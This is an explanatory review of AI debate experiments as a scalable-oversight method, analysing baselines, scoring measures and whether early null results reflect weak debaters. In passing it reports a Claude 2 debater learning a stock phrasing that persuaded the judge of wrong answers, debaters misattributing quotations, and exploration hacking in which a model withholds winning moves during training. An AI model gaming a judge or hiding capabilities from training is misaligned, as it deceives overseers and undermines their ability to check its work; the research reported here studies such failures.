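# Do stronger or debate-trained models explain away the early null results for AI debate?

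## How debate experiments work and how they are scored

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their work. Two AI models, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. Supporters hope the judge will choose the right answer more often after hearing both sides than it would alone.

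Several early tests of debate found little or no benefit. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges did no better when GPT-4 argued both sides than when they questioned a single AI advocate. The researchers suggested that the model might not yet argue well enough. Some later tests with stronger debaters found more benefit. Perhaps the first debaters were too weak, but a later test may also have used a better judge, other questions or a weaker baseline, and any of these could produce the same change. What we can conclude depends on how researchers set up these experiments and what they count.

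### The 2018 proposal

Developers train today's AI assistants largely on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for tasks where people cannot reliably judge an answer on their own. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour. For harder ones, such as making a robot do a backflip, the person cannot demonstrate it but can recognise success. For still harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether it is real, so someone has to criticise the criticism. In a debate, two agents criticise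 each other's claims until they reach one that the judge can check.

Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making brief statements up to a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice says the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument to its end, rather than survey everything there is to know about Bali and Alaska.

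Irving and colleagues also gave a mathematical analogy. Suppose the judge can only do quick checks, meaning computations whose time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. By inspecting answers directly, this judge can settle problems whose solutions are quick to verify (the class NP). With two perfect debaters, it can settle everything in PSPACE, which includes finding perfect play in board games of limited length. They called this an analogy because real models do not play perfectly.

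Debate relies on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The original proposal treated this as an empirical claim that could hold in one setting and fail in another. Where it holds, honesty should be the winning strategy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a formal version, showing that if a suitable debate protocol exists for a class of questions, the side arguing for the correct answer always has the larger expected pay-off. This result assumes optimal play, and no experiment has debaters known to play that well.

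The 2018 proposal was a way to train models. The agents would debate copies of themselves, with the judge's verdict as the reward (self-play training). After training, they could state their answers without debating, because training would already have penalised answers that could not survive a challenge. Most experiments since then have instead prompted an existing model to argue and tested whether the judge does better. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did this and described it as a proxy, because the theory only offers guarantees for debaters whose training has converged. If a prompted model argues badly, that tells us little about what training would produce. Even one that argues well has not yet had any incentive to learn the judge's weaknesses.

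### One debate, turn by turn

To test debate, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge cannot find alone. Much of the literature takes them from *QuALITY*, a multiple-choice reading test. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to read whole texts, averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and write questions about them. One group of checkers then answered with no time limit, while another had 45 seconds per question, enough to skim or search for a keyword. If most of the hurried readers missed the answer and those without a time limit found it, the question went into the HARD subset, which contains 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. Fresh readers with the full text, voting in groups of three, answered 89.1% of a sample of HARD questions correctly.

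For each debate, the experimenters keep two of the four answer options: the correct one and the wrong one that checkers marked as the best distractor. The debaters read the story, but the judge sees only the parts of it they quote. This hidden-text setting weakens the judge by withholding information, regardless of the judge's ability. The stories are mostly old science fiction, so judges are unlikely to know the answers beforehand. In Michael and colleagues' data, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct in 91% of debates.

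*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes several full transcripts. One question is who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. In both candidate answers, she is the friend and neighbour of a boy called Eddie and goes hiking with him. In answer A, the correct one, they are prospecting, find no trace of radioactivity and have lunch. In answer B, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

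In the first round, the debaters, two copies of one model, write at the same time without seeing each other's text. A's debater quotes Eddie insisting that there must be uranium nearby and, later, proposing that they eat their sandwiches and go home. B's debater quotes Eddie explaining how scientists make ordinary elements radioactive. Both sets of quotations are genuine. In the second round, each debater has read the other's opening. A's debater objects that the isotope lesson takes place after the hike, over dinner, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. B's debater quotes another genuine passage, on heat and chain reactions, and calls the hike an educational journey. In the third round, A's debater repeats the order of events, while B's debater falls back on the weaker claim that Teena keeps learning from Eddie throughout the story. The human judge then reads the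 transcript and gives answer A a confidence of 85%, because the isotope conversation seems to belong to the dinner.

B's opening would have looked sound if an opponent who had read the story had not shown that the quotation came from the wrong scene. The 2018 proposal relies on opponents exposing errors in this way.

Khan and colleagues fixed the length of each debate at three rounds and capped each argument at 150 words, because model judges tend to favour longer arguments. A program marks the quotations that match the story word for word, and the instructions tell judges to trust only those. The program checks only the wording, so a debater can still attribute a real quotation to the wrong speaker. This happened in a debate about what a character named Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul is a visitor to Earth researching a source of meat, and he talks to another visitor who is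 scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The debater with the wrong answer attributed the scout's words to Paul. Its opponent kept repeating the same quotation about meat and never used the story's next line, in which Paul frowns at the scouting because it could spoil good meat. The judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence. A better debater would probably have won, and the "too weak" defence of debate relies on cases like this one.

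Michael and colleagues ran a looser version in which judges could comment after each round and chose when to stop, with a small score penalty for every extra round. Each round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

### What researchers compare debate with

If a judge answers 75% of questions correctly after a debate, the debate may have helped a lot or not at all, depending on how well the same judge would have done without it. The studies use several baselines for this comparison, and the results depend on which baseline they use.

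| Protocol | Who argues | What the judge has when deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | nobody | the question and two answers |
| Single consultancy | one model, for an answer the experimenters assign | one side's case |
| Ensembled consultancy | one consultant for each answer | each case in a separate sitting; the experimenters average the two verdicts |
| Double consultancy | one consultant for each answer, neither seeing the other's text | both cases together |
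| Open consultancy | one model, for the answer it prefers | one side's case |
| Debate | two debaters who can answer each other | both cases and the rebuttals |
| Full access | nobody | the question, two answers and the source text |

Direct answering is the floor, and full access is a reasonable ceiling for the hidden-text setting. In the shared-information setting, the judge sees everything the debaters see and is weaker only in ability, so full access and direct answering are the same. The question is then whether the judge does better with debaters than without them.

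Consultancy is the main baseline. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a non-expert judges a single expert they cannot trust. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer exactly half the time. This gives the judge the same even odds as in a debate, though the researchers noted that a model trained with RLHF may well be right more than half the time. The consultant can write twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge reads about the same amount in either protocol. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. In its summary of the experiments, debate leads to more correct verdicts than consultancy if the consultant has to defend the wrong answer in half of the cases. That result depends a good deal on how often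 the consultant is wrong.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) added ensembled and double consultancy as tougher baselines. In a debate, unlike in a single consultancy, the judge hears both sides and the sides respond to each other. In double consultancy, the judge still hears both sides, but they don't respond to each other. If debate beats single consultancy by a wide margin but double consultancy only slightly, the judge gained mostly from having two cases to compare, and the rebuttals, which are supposed to be the point of debate, added little.

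Open consultancy is closer to how people use AI models, since the model defends the answer it would give on its own. Kenton and colleagues approximated it by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. When asked directly, the model chose the correct answer for 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the text questions without a hidden source and 71% of the questions with images. They built open debate the same way, with one debater defending the answer it chose and the opponent defending the other.

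### The measures

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. For debate, researchers usually measure it with two copies of the same model, so that neither side has an advantage in skill. For consultancy they average over the two assignments:

accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant argues for the right answer + accuracy when it argues for the wrong one)

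Accuracy has an awkward failure mode. Models trained to be honest often concede when told to defend a falsehood. If the debater with the wrong answer always gave up, judge accuracy would be 100%, and the protocol would still be useless for questions where the debaters do not know the answer. For this reason Khan and colleagues advise against tuning debaters for accuracy. They tuned for persuasiveness, which they measured by win rate:

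win rate of debater 1 = (number of questions on which the judge picks debater 1's answer) / (number of questions)

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the two debaters argue every question twice, swapping sides, and the researchers average the results. Debater 1 counts as more persuasive than debater 2 if its average win rate is above one half. A model debating a copy of itself would have a win rate of about one half however good it was, so win rates have to come from matches between different models.

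With many debaters, researchers condense the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If E1 and E2 are the two ratings, then

expected win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

A 100-point rating lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time, and a 200-point lead to 76%. The program picks the ratings whose predictions come closest to the observed win rates. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Ratings also depend on the judge, and Khan and colleagues got different ratings from the same debates when they changed the judge model.

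Win rate and Elo can be used as training signals because neither requires anyone to know the correct answer. When researchers do know it, they can give each model one rating for defending the correct answer and another for defending an incorrect one. The difference between the two ratings directly tests the 2018 claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, for that model, judge and set of questions.

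The last measure, performance gap recovered, places a protocol between the floor and the ceiling:

performance gap recovered = (accuracy under the protocol − accuracy under direct answering) / (accuracy with full access − accuracy under direct answering)

A judge who scores 50% alone, 90% with the story and 70% after a debate has recovered half the gap. This measure is useful for comparing judges of different ability, but it is unstable when the gap is small. If a judge scores 70% without the story and 75% with it, one extra percentage point of accuracy equals 20% of the gap.

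### A judge who agrees too easily

Consider an invented judge who sides with the consultant 95% of the time when the consultant is right and 87% of the time when it is wrong. The judge does notice something, because it agrees a little less often with falsehoods. But in the second case it is correct only in the remaining 13%, so its accuracy is

(95 + 13) / 2 = 54%

That is barely better than chance. In general, if the judge agrees with a right consultant at rate p and with a wrong one at rate q, accuracy is ½ + (p − q)/2. Accuracy depends only on the difference between the two rates, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores exactly 50%, however good the arguments are.

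Arnesen and colleagues found this problem in a real judge. Before they retrained it, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. By the formula, if such a judge's overall rate of agreement is w, and w is at least one half, its accuracy cannot exceed 1.5 − w, which it reaches if it always agrees with a correct consultant. The limit is 78% at 72% agreement and 59% at the invented judge's 91%.

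This also affects how to read the common graphs in which judge accuracy falls as consultants become more persuasive. A consultant's win rate is the rate at which the judge agrees with it. Once that rate is high, raising it further necessarily lowers the maximum possible accuracy, and at a win rate of 100% accuracy is 50% by definition. Khan and colleagues added this point (100% win rate, 50% accuracy) when they fitted their line for consultancy. The decline is a good reason for caution about training a model to please a judge who hears only one side, but it is weaker evidence that opposition keeps a judge accurate.

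A debate judge hears two advocates and must reject one, so a general tendency to agree favours neither. Part of debate's lead over single consultancy may therefore come from removing the effect of the judge's deference, and that part would appear even if the debaters never engaged with each other. Double consultancy also removes this effect, without any rebuttal, and in the study by Arnesen and colleagues it closed most of the gap between single consultancy and debate.

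Ensembling is another way to correct for a consistent bias. Suppose the invented judge's figures were its confidences in the right answer on one question: 95% after hearing the consultant arguing for it and 13% after hearing the other consultant. The average is 54%, so the judge is scored as correct even though it believed whichever consultant it heard. Arnesen and colleagues also reduced the bias directly, by training their judge on human verdicts until its confidence better matched the even odds.

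In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant is as accurate as the consultant. On the hidden-text questions of Kenton and colleagues, that judge would score 88%, but the same judge would score 50% if the experimenters assigned the answers. Debate could therefore look like a great success compared with assigned consultancy and a failure compared with open consultancy.

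### Level, lead and trend

A study of debate can report how accurate the judges are, how much their accuracy exceeds some baseline, or how it changes as the debaters improve. Authors and readers often confuse these measures, and the early null results look different depending on which one is used.

The level shows whether the verdicts are good enough to use, for instance as training labels. It depends heavily on how hard the questions are and how capable the judge is, so levels from different studies are hard to compare.

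Debate's lead depends just as much on the baseline. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task, but they thought consultancy was probably a weak opponent because consultants were sometimes forced to argue for wrong answers. They would consider it strong evidence for debate if it clearly beat direct answering, or if it matched full access to the text on tasks that have one.

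The "too weak" defence predicts that judges will do better as debaters get better, but a rising trend does not by itself make debate useful. If a judge scores 70% alone, 60% after hearing weak debaters and 64% after hearing stronger ones, the trend supports the defence, but the judge is still better off ignoring the debate. The claim that even stronger debaters would raise the score above 70% is an extrapolation, and some studies find that the improvement levels off.

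Showing a trend also requires a comparison in which only the debaters change. Khan and colleagues did this within their own study by having twenty debaters of differing strength argue the same questions before the same judge. But more than the debaters changed between the earlier null result with GPT-4 and their positive result. They used a newer model and best-of-N selection (sampling several arguments and keeping the one a model predicts the judge will prefer), but they also recruited different judges and fixed the number of rounds, whereas the earlier judges chose when to stop. Debater skill may well account for most of the difference between the two studies, but comparing them cannot show this.

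## The early null results and what each one tested

The "too weak" defence of AI debaters does not apply to the first two null results, because people wrote all the arguments in both of the 2022 experiments that reported no benefit from debate. Null results with model debaters came a year later, from two experiments with GPT-4 and Claude 2, each of which looked for a different effect and did not find it.

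### Arguments written by people

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether arguments for each of two candidate answers help a reader. They wanted to collect such arguments as examples for training models, and ran this test before training any. They took stories and questions from a draft of QuALITY and hired 14 experienced writers through Upwork, a freelancing site. A writer argued for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one in at most 500 characters, and picked one to three supporting excerpts from the story. When a judge chose their answer, writers earned a bonus of ten cents if it was correct and fifty cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

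The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had 90 seconds per question and could open and search the whole story, which judges in the hidden-text experiments cannot do. Some had only the story, some also had the writers' excerpts, and some had the story, the excerpts and the arguments.

The excerpts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not help further. About half of the questions used a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers considered the best distractor. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and excerpts, and 71.7% with the story, excerpts and arguments. Judges also did best with excerpts and no arguments on two other groups of questions, whose wrong answers were chosen differently.

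This baseline is harder to beat than it looks because it includes the excerpts, which each writer chose in order to win. In the later hidden-text experiments, quotations and arguments both count as part of the debate, and a judge answering directly gets neither. Scored that way, the 2022 protocol would have shown a gain of 3.7 points on the questions above (71.7% against 68.0%). Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from adding the writers' arguments to the excerpts they had chosen.

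Judges may not have made much use of the arguments. The median judge spent 54 seconds on a question with excerpts alone and 57 seconds when there were also two arguments, so most judges must have either skimmed the arguments or spent less time in the story. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, in some cases after finding them too misleading. The two groups were about equally accurate. Still, judges chose an answer 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words in its argument, although arguments for correct answers were not longer on average than arguments for wrong ones.

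The researchers suspected that the arguments failed because the writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the other side's case. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up later that year, added a round of rebuttal in which professional writers wrote a counter-argument to each existing argument. To get better judges, the researchers recruited 32 freelancers and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. They also gave the judges five minutes per judgment instead of 90 seconds. Each judge decided once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. Judges in the comparison condition saw the story and the excerpts but no arguments.

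After the openings, judges who saw the arguments were correct on 72.8% of questions, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw no arguments. Rebuttal was supposed to make the format work, but after the counter-arguments, accuracy fell to 72.2% for judges who saw the arguments and stayed at 74.8% for those who did not.

Judges could also abstain, and in part of the experiment the researchers changed the payments so that answering only made sense for a judge who was at least 75% sure. Under those payments, judges abstained on about a fifth of the questions after the counter-arguments, and they were right on 83% of the questions they answered, both with the arguments and without them. The arguments, the extra turn and the payments had no statistically significant effect on how often judges were right when they answered. The small drop in accuracy under the weaker incentive was not significant either,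 so the study is better evidence that the arguments didn't help judges than that they harmed accuracy.

Raters thought the human writers' arguments were good. Four raters scored the arguments for four randomly chosen stories from 1 to 10, where 10 meant the best argument possible. Opening arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1. About nine in ten counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were attacking. The writers had read the story and had a financial stake in the verdict. They were not trained debaters, and a score of 7 leaves room for improvement, but blaming weak human writers is very different from the original explanation, which was that language models of the time could not argue.

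The remaining explanation is the format, which Michael and colleagues cited as a reason their own results differed. Writers in the 2022 studies never had to defend a claim beyond one refutation, so they risked little by making a misleading one. Judges could not ask questions, but they could look at the story themselves, so they may have paid little attention to what the writers told them. This last difference seems especially important because judges in the two-turn study answered about three quarters of the questions correctly without any arguments. That left the arguments much less room to help than when the text is hidden and judges start close to 50%.

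Parrish and colleagues suggested instead that debate may not suit reading comprehension and might do better on highly technical tasks. They noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were debatable even for someone who had read the whole story. Later results fit this explanation less well. Michael and colleagues, and then Khan and colleagues, got positive results with questions from the same dataset when they hid the story from the judge.

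### Human debaters and GPT-4 debaters

Michael and colleagues had people and GPT-4 argue in both debates and consultancies. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with a background in Jewish legal argument. They completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023.

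| Who argued | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

When people argued, debate beat consultancy by ten points (p = 0.04, so a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the protocols were equally good). When GPT-4 argued, there was no significant difference between the two.

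GPT-4's debates helped the judges, whose accuracy rose from near chance to 78%. But unlike the 2022 studies, this one had no condition in which judges saw only the quotations, so we cannot tell how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from the quotations.

The sample was too small to establish that GPT-4 debate gives no advantage. If we treat the sessions as independent, a two-point deficit with 87 and 76 sessions has a 95% confidence interval running from about 14.5 points worse for debate to 10.5 points better. The data are compatible with GPT-4 debaters helping as much as human debaters did. The small sample also makes the contrast between human and GPT-4 debaters uncertain. Debate's lead was 12 points larger with human debaters, but that difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error, well short of the usual threshold for significance. The sessions were also not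 quite independent, as the researchers acknowledged, because they ran several debates on some questions and on most stories.

Timing is also a problem, because the researchers only developed the consultancy baseline in June 2023 and added the AI debaters in July, by which time the mix of participants had changed. They checked for this by modelling each judge's skill separately. The advantage of human debate over human consultancy remained significant, but only barely (p = 0.0487). The gap between human debate and GPT-4 debate, 84% against 78%, was not significant before or after this check. Michael and colleagues' claim that debate improves as debaters become more skilled therefore relies on a difference that could easily be noise.

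The transcripts give better evidence that GPT-4 was a weak debater. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, so a pair could quote up to 500 per round. Human pairs quoted 362 new characters per round, and GPT-4 pairs quoted 127. In debates, 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated debaters from 1 to 5 on how well they engaged with their opponents. GPT-4 averaged 1.6 and people averaged 2.5.

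The judges' confidence followed a similar pattern. Michael and colleagues measured how far each round moved a judge's confidence towards the right answer, using a logarithmic scale that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. On this scale, one bit would take a judge from even odds to certainty in the right answer. Human debates conveyed 0.09 bits per round, while GPT-4 debates conveyed 0.00. Judges of GPT-4 debates often picked the right answer, but they were confidently wrong often enough to cancel the gain.

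GPT-4's weakness also strengthened the consultancy baseline. Judges of a GPT-4 consultant were right 74% of the time when it defended the correct answer and 87% of the time when it defended the wrong one, perhaps because its clumsy lies were a clearer signal than its true claims. Human consultants with the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time. If GPT-4 had lied as well as the human consultants did, the consultancy score would have been lower, and debate might have come out ahead without improving. The researchers thought this weakness might come partly from training GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, and said they might not have worked hard enough on its prompt.

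Even in the human debates, the debaters could have done better. The researchers sorted the roughly two dozen wrong verdicts by cause, often assigning several causes to one verdict. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. But in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% the judge had ended the debate after a single round, before either side could reply. A stronger debater would find more evidence, but it would not necessarily make the judge more attentive or patient, and the dishonest debater would get stronger too. Judges also varied a great deal, and two made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them.

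### Claude 2 debaters trained against a judge

The third group of researchers trained their debaters. Radhakrishnan's post *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes work at the AI company Anthropic in which the debaters and the judge were both versions of Claude 2. The questions again came from QuALITY, with the story hidden from the judge. Arnesen and colleagues later cited this work as an attempt to train debaters that "failed to show significant increases in evaluator accuracy", but Bowman's later 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, report that judge accuracy in the same project rose from 73% to 78% during training.

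The two accounts are consistent because Radhakrishnan trained the judge as well as the debaters. The debater model wrote one argument for each answer, and the judge model read both. Reinforcement learning then rewarded each argument according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer over the other one. Nobody told the debaters which answer was correct. Radhakrishnan trained the judge by supervised learning on the arguments and the correct answers. The training used 1,586 questions, and Radhakrishnan held back another 500 for testing.

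On the held-back questions, the judge scored 73.1% before training, 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. Bowman rounded the first and last figures to 73% and 78%. Each figure pools debates from all the debater versions, so the only difference between them is how much training the judge had received. The increase therefore shows that the judge got better at judging, not that better debaters helped it. Bowman mentions on the slide that the judge was also training, but lists the rise in accuracy next to the debaters' gain of 100 Elo points, so a reader could easily assume that better debaters caused the rise.

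In a separate comparison, Radhakrishnan plotted judge accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings for each stage of the judge's training and saw no strong effect. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection each made the debaters more persuasive, and the gains added up when he combined them, but judge accuracy can stay the same if the honest and dishonest sides improve equally.

Arnesen and colleagues summarize this flat trend fairly, but readers could conclude from their description that accuracy never rose. Calling the result a success for stronger debaters would be just as misleading.

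Radhakrishnan suggested that the trend was flat because of the "capability levels of current models". This is the simplest form of the "too weak" defence, and he did not test it. He had some grounds for it, since in earlier attempts at Anthropic, debaters had not engaged with their opponents and had lost coherence over several rounds. To avoid these problems, he had each debater write a single opening statement without seeing the other side's.

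Because of that design, the flat trend is limited evidence about debate. The judge read two cases with no replies, as in double consultancy, though Radhakrishnan's debaters did train on verdicts that weighed both cases together. The experiment could not test whether better rebuttals help a judge, because the debaters wrote no rebuttals. The debaters' improvement, about 100 Elo points, may also have been too small to reveal a trend. Khan and colleagues later found an upward trend using a wider range of debaters built from four models.

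The post also included positive results. Radhakrishnan trained a "blind" judge on the same questions, showing it only the question and the two answers. Its accuracy on the held-back questions stayed at about 67% throughout. The judge that read the arguments was 5.9 points more accurate than the blind judge before training and 10.7 points more accurate at the end, so it must have learned something about the arguments. Radhakrishnan did not compare debate with consultancy, so the experiment cannot show whether two opposed arguments worked better than one.

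It is less clear what the judge learned. In initial experiments, before Radhakrishnan began training the judge alongside the debater, the debater had learned a form of words that persuaded the judge. When arguing for a wrong answer, it would concede that the correct answer might look right "at first glance" and then claim that a closer look favoured its own side. Training the judge in parallel solved that problem. But a judge that learns from correct answers can also learn to spot the habits of one debater, and some of its 4.6-point gain may come from this. The judge would also need to work on subjects where nobody can supply the answers. Radhakrishnan proposed testing this by freezing a trained judge and giving it an unfamiliar task, and Bowman listed transfer to new domains as a next step.

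When Radhakrishnan matched debaters of unequal strength, judge accuracy depended heavily on which side had the better debater. The most trained judge handled this best but still had plenty of room for improvement.

### Sorting the null results

Weak models could explain only the null results from studies in which models did the arguing. In all four studies, the judge had limited information, because the story was hidden or there was too little time to read it. The question of weakness comes up again, in a different form, in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments in the shared-information setting. The table's figures for the single-turn study cover only questions whose wrong answer met both selection tests. Its figures for the two-turn study were measured after the counter-arguments, under the weaker incentive to abstain.

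| Kind of null result | Study | Who argued | What the researchers found | Could weak AI debaters explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain over a baseline | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Freelance writers | 71.7% with arguments, 73.3% with excerpts alone | No, people wrote the arguments |
| No gain over a baseline | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Professional writers | 72.2% with arguments, 74.8% with excerpts alone | No, people wrote the arguments |
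| No gain from model debaters in particular | Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% in debate, 80% in consultancy (84% and 74% with people arguing) | Possibly, but the sample was also too small to rule out a ten-point gain |
| No upward trend | Radhakrishnan | Claude 2, with reinforcement learning and best-of-N | No clear rise in accuracy with debater Elo at any stage of the judge's training | Possibly, but the debaters also had no chance to reply to each other |

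## The argument that the debaters were too weak

The researchers behind both null results with model debaters suggested that the debaters were too weak, but they did not test this. Written out in full, the defence has three premises:

1. The debaters in the null study lacked an ability that debate relies on, such as finding the flaw in a wrong argument and showing it to the judge.
2. With the judge and the baseline held fixed, more of this ability raises judge accuracy under debate by more than it raises accuracy under the baseline.
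3. The gain appears on the kind of task that produced the null result.

If all three are true, the null result does not count against debate.

Transcripts can show that a debater was weak, as GPT-4's repeated quotations did, but not that the weakness caused the null result. Another problem might have produced the same result even with stronger debaters, and finding out requires running the experiment again with them.

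The task used in the new experiment also matters. Stronger debaters may help a judge who cannot see a story, because they find and quote more of it. That would not explain a null result on maths problems, where the judge sees everything but cannot work out the answer.

Even if this argument succeeds, it removes a piece of evidence against debate without adding any in its favour. The null result is still an accurate record of how debate performed with that year's models.

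Still, the defence fits the way supporters expect to use debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer could argue that a model trained through debate will not sabotage the company's research. Two claims in the outline are that the model has become good at the debate game and that being good at the game makes it mostly honest. An experiment with poor debaters does not test the claim about honesty.

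### Five things people call weak

The debater may not know enough. In a 2024 LessWrong comment, Dan Valentine, a co-author of Khan and colleagues' study, said that before settling on stories hidden from the judge, his team had tried using GPT-4 as both debater and judge, with no extra information for either. On questions that GPT-4 usually got right alone, reading a debate mostly made it less accurate, which Valentine attributed to added noise. On questions it got wrong, the debaters were the same model and could not produce valid arguments either. He did not consider this strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on it and had not trained anything.

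A debater can also argue badly even when it has all the information it needs, as GPT-4 did in Michael and colleagues' experiment. Better prompts or best-of-N selection might improve a debater's arguments without making it more knowledgeable.

A capable and articulate model may still be a weak debater because it has never been trained to debate. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study with human judges, argues that debate needs as much investment as rival methods before anyone can expect it to compete with them. Switching to a newer chatbot would not provide that investment. Training could also fail in a way that looks like weakness. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning moves during training so that training does not reinforce them. The model would then leave out good counterarguments it could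 have made.

Sometimes the judge is too weak, not the debaters. Valentine reported that debate beat the baselines by a wide margin when GPT-4-Turbo judged, helped only slightly when Claude 2.1 judged, and gave no clear signal when GPT-3.5 judged. He concluded that a judge needs roughly GPT-4's ability to be useful. A researcher who had tried only GPT-3.5 as the judge could easily have blamed the debaters.

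Finally, the protocol can be weak, for example if it gives the debaters little or no chance to reply to each other. Buhl and colleagues write that debate has generally improved judges' performance, except in some set-ups with fewer rounds or a smaller information gap between debaters and judge. They cite Parrish and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues as the exceptions, and their explanation doesn't involve the debaters' skill.

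The "too weak" defence is that the debaters lacked knowledge, skill or training. A weak judge and a weak protocol are rival explanations, though a defender of debate may welcome them just as much. Experiments often change several of these factors at once. Replacing GPT-4 with a newer model, for example, changes both knowledge and skill.

### Which results would support the defence

Suppose a judge answers 60% of questions correctly alone and 66% after either double consultancy or debate. This is a null result because debate does no better than double consultancy. Another team repeats the experiment with debaters it believes are stronger. The figures in the table are invented. Each cell gives judge accuracy in the first experiment, then in the repeat.

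| What happens in the repeat | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | What the pattern favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate gains much more than consultancy | 60% → 60% | 66% → 68% | 66% → 76% | The "too weak" defence |
| Debate and consultancy gain equally | 60% → 60% | 66% → 76% | 66% → 76% | Better advisers help, whether or not they answer each other |
| Everything rises, including the judge alone | 60% → 70% | 66% → 76% | 66% → 76% | A better judge or easier questions |
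| Nothing moves, although the new debaters easily beat the old ones | 60% → 60% | 66% → 66% | 66% → 66% | A limit in the judge, the protocol or debate itself |
| Nothing moves, and the new debaters barely beat the old ones | 60% → 60% | 66% → 66% | 66% → 66% | Nothing, because the defence remains untested |

Debate accuracy rises by ten points in three of these cases, but only one supports the defence. If a paper reported only debate accuracy, readers couldn't tell the three cases apart.

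If single consultancy is the baseline, debate's lead could also grow just because a more persuasive consultant misled the judge more often. The argument that the debaters were too weak therefore holds only if the judge's accuracy under debate itself rises.

Detecting the supporting pattern takes a lot of data. Debate gains ten points and consultancy gains two, so the evidence is the eight-point difference between those gains. With independent verdicts, that difference reaches twice its standard error only at about 530 verdicts in each of the four conditions, several times as many as Michael and colleagues had. Researchers need fewer verdicts if they use the same questions in every condition, but a small experiment neither confirms nor refutes the defence, whether or not it finds a difference.

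### A test stated in advance

Valentine also wanted to see GPT-5, which did not exist yet, debate in the shared-information setting with GPT-4 as the judge. The questions should be ones that GPT-5 answers much better than GPT-4 when each works alone. If GPT-4 did no better after the debates than it did alone, he wrote, "that would be an update against debate for me."

The gap between the two models matters because the debaters need to know things the judge doesn't. If GPT-4, the judge, scored 60% alone and GPT-5, the debater, scored 90%, the debaters could answer many questions that the judge gets wrong. It would then be disappointing if the judge still scored 60% after reading their arguments. If the models scored 85% and 88%, a judge that didn't improve would be only weak evidence against debate.

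This test is demanding in that the judge has to beat its own unaided score, but passing it would not show that the opposition between the debaters helped. A single GPT-5 adviser might have helped the judge as much, so the experiment would also need a consultancy condition.

If debate failed Valentine's test, a defender could still blame the lack of training, because Valentine did not ask for debaters trained to debate. His test also uses a judge that only just meets his own standard, since he put the minimum for a useful judge at about GPT-4's level.

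### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The defence assumes that a stronger honest debater will expose more errors. But the dishonest debater gets stronger too, and one kind of dishonest argument may be very hard to expose however skilled the honest debater is.

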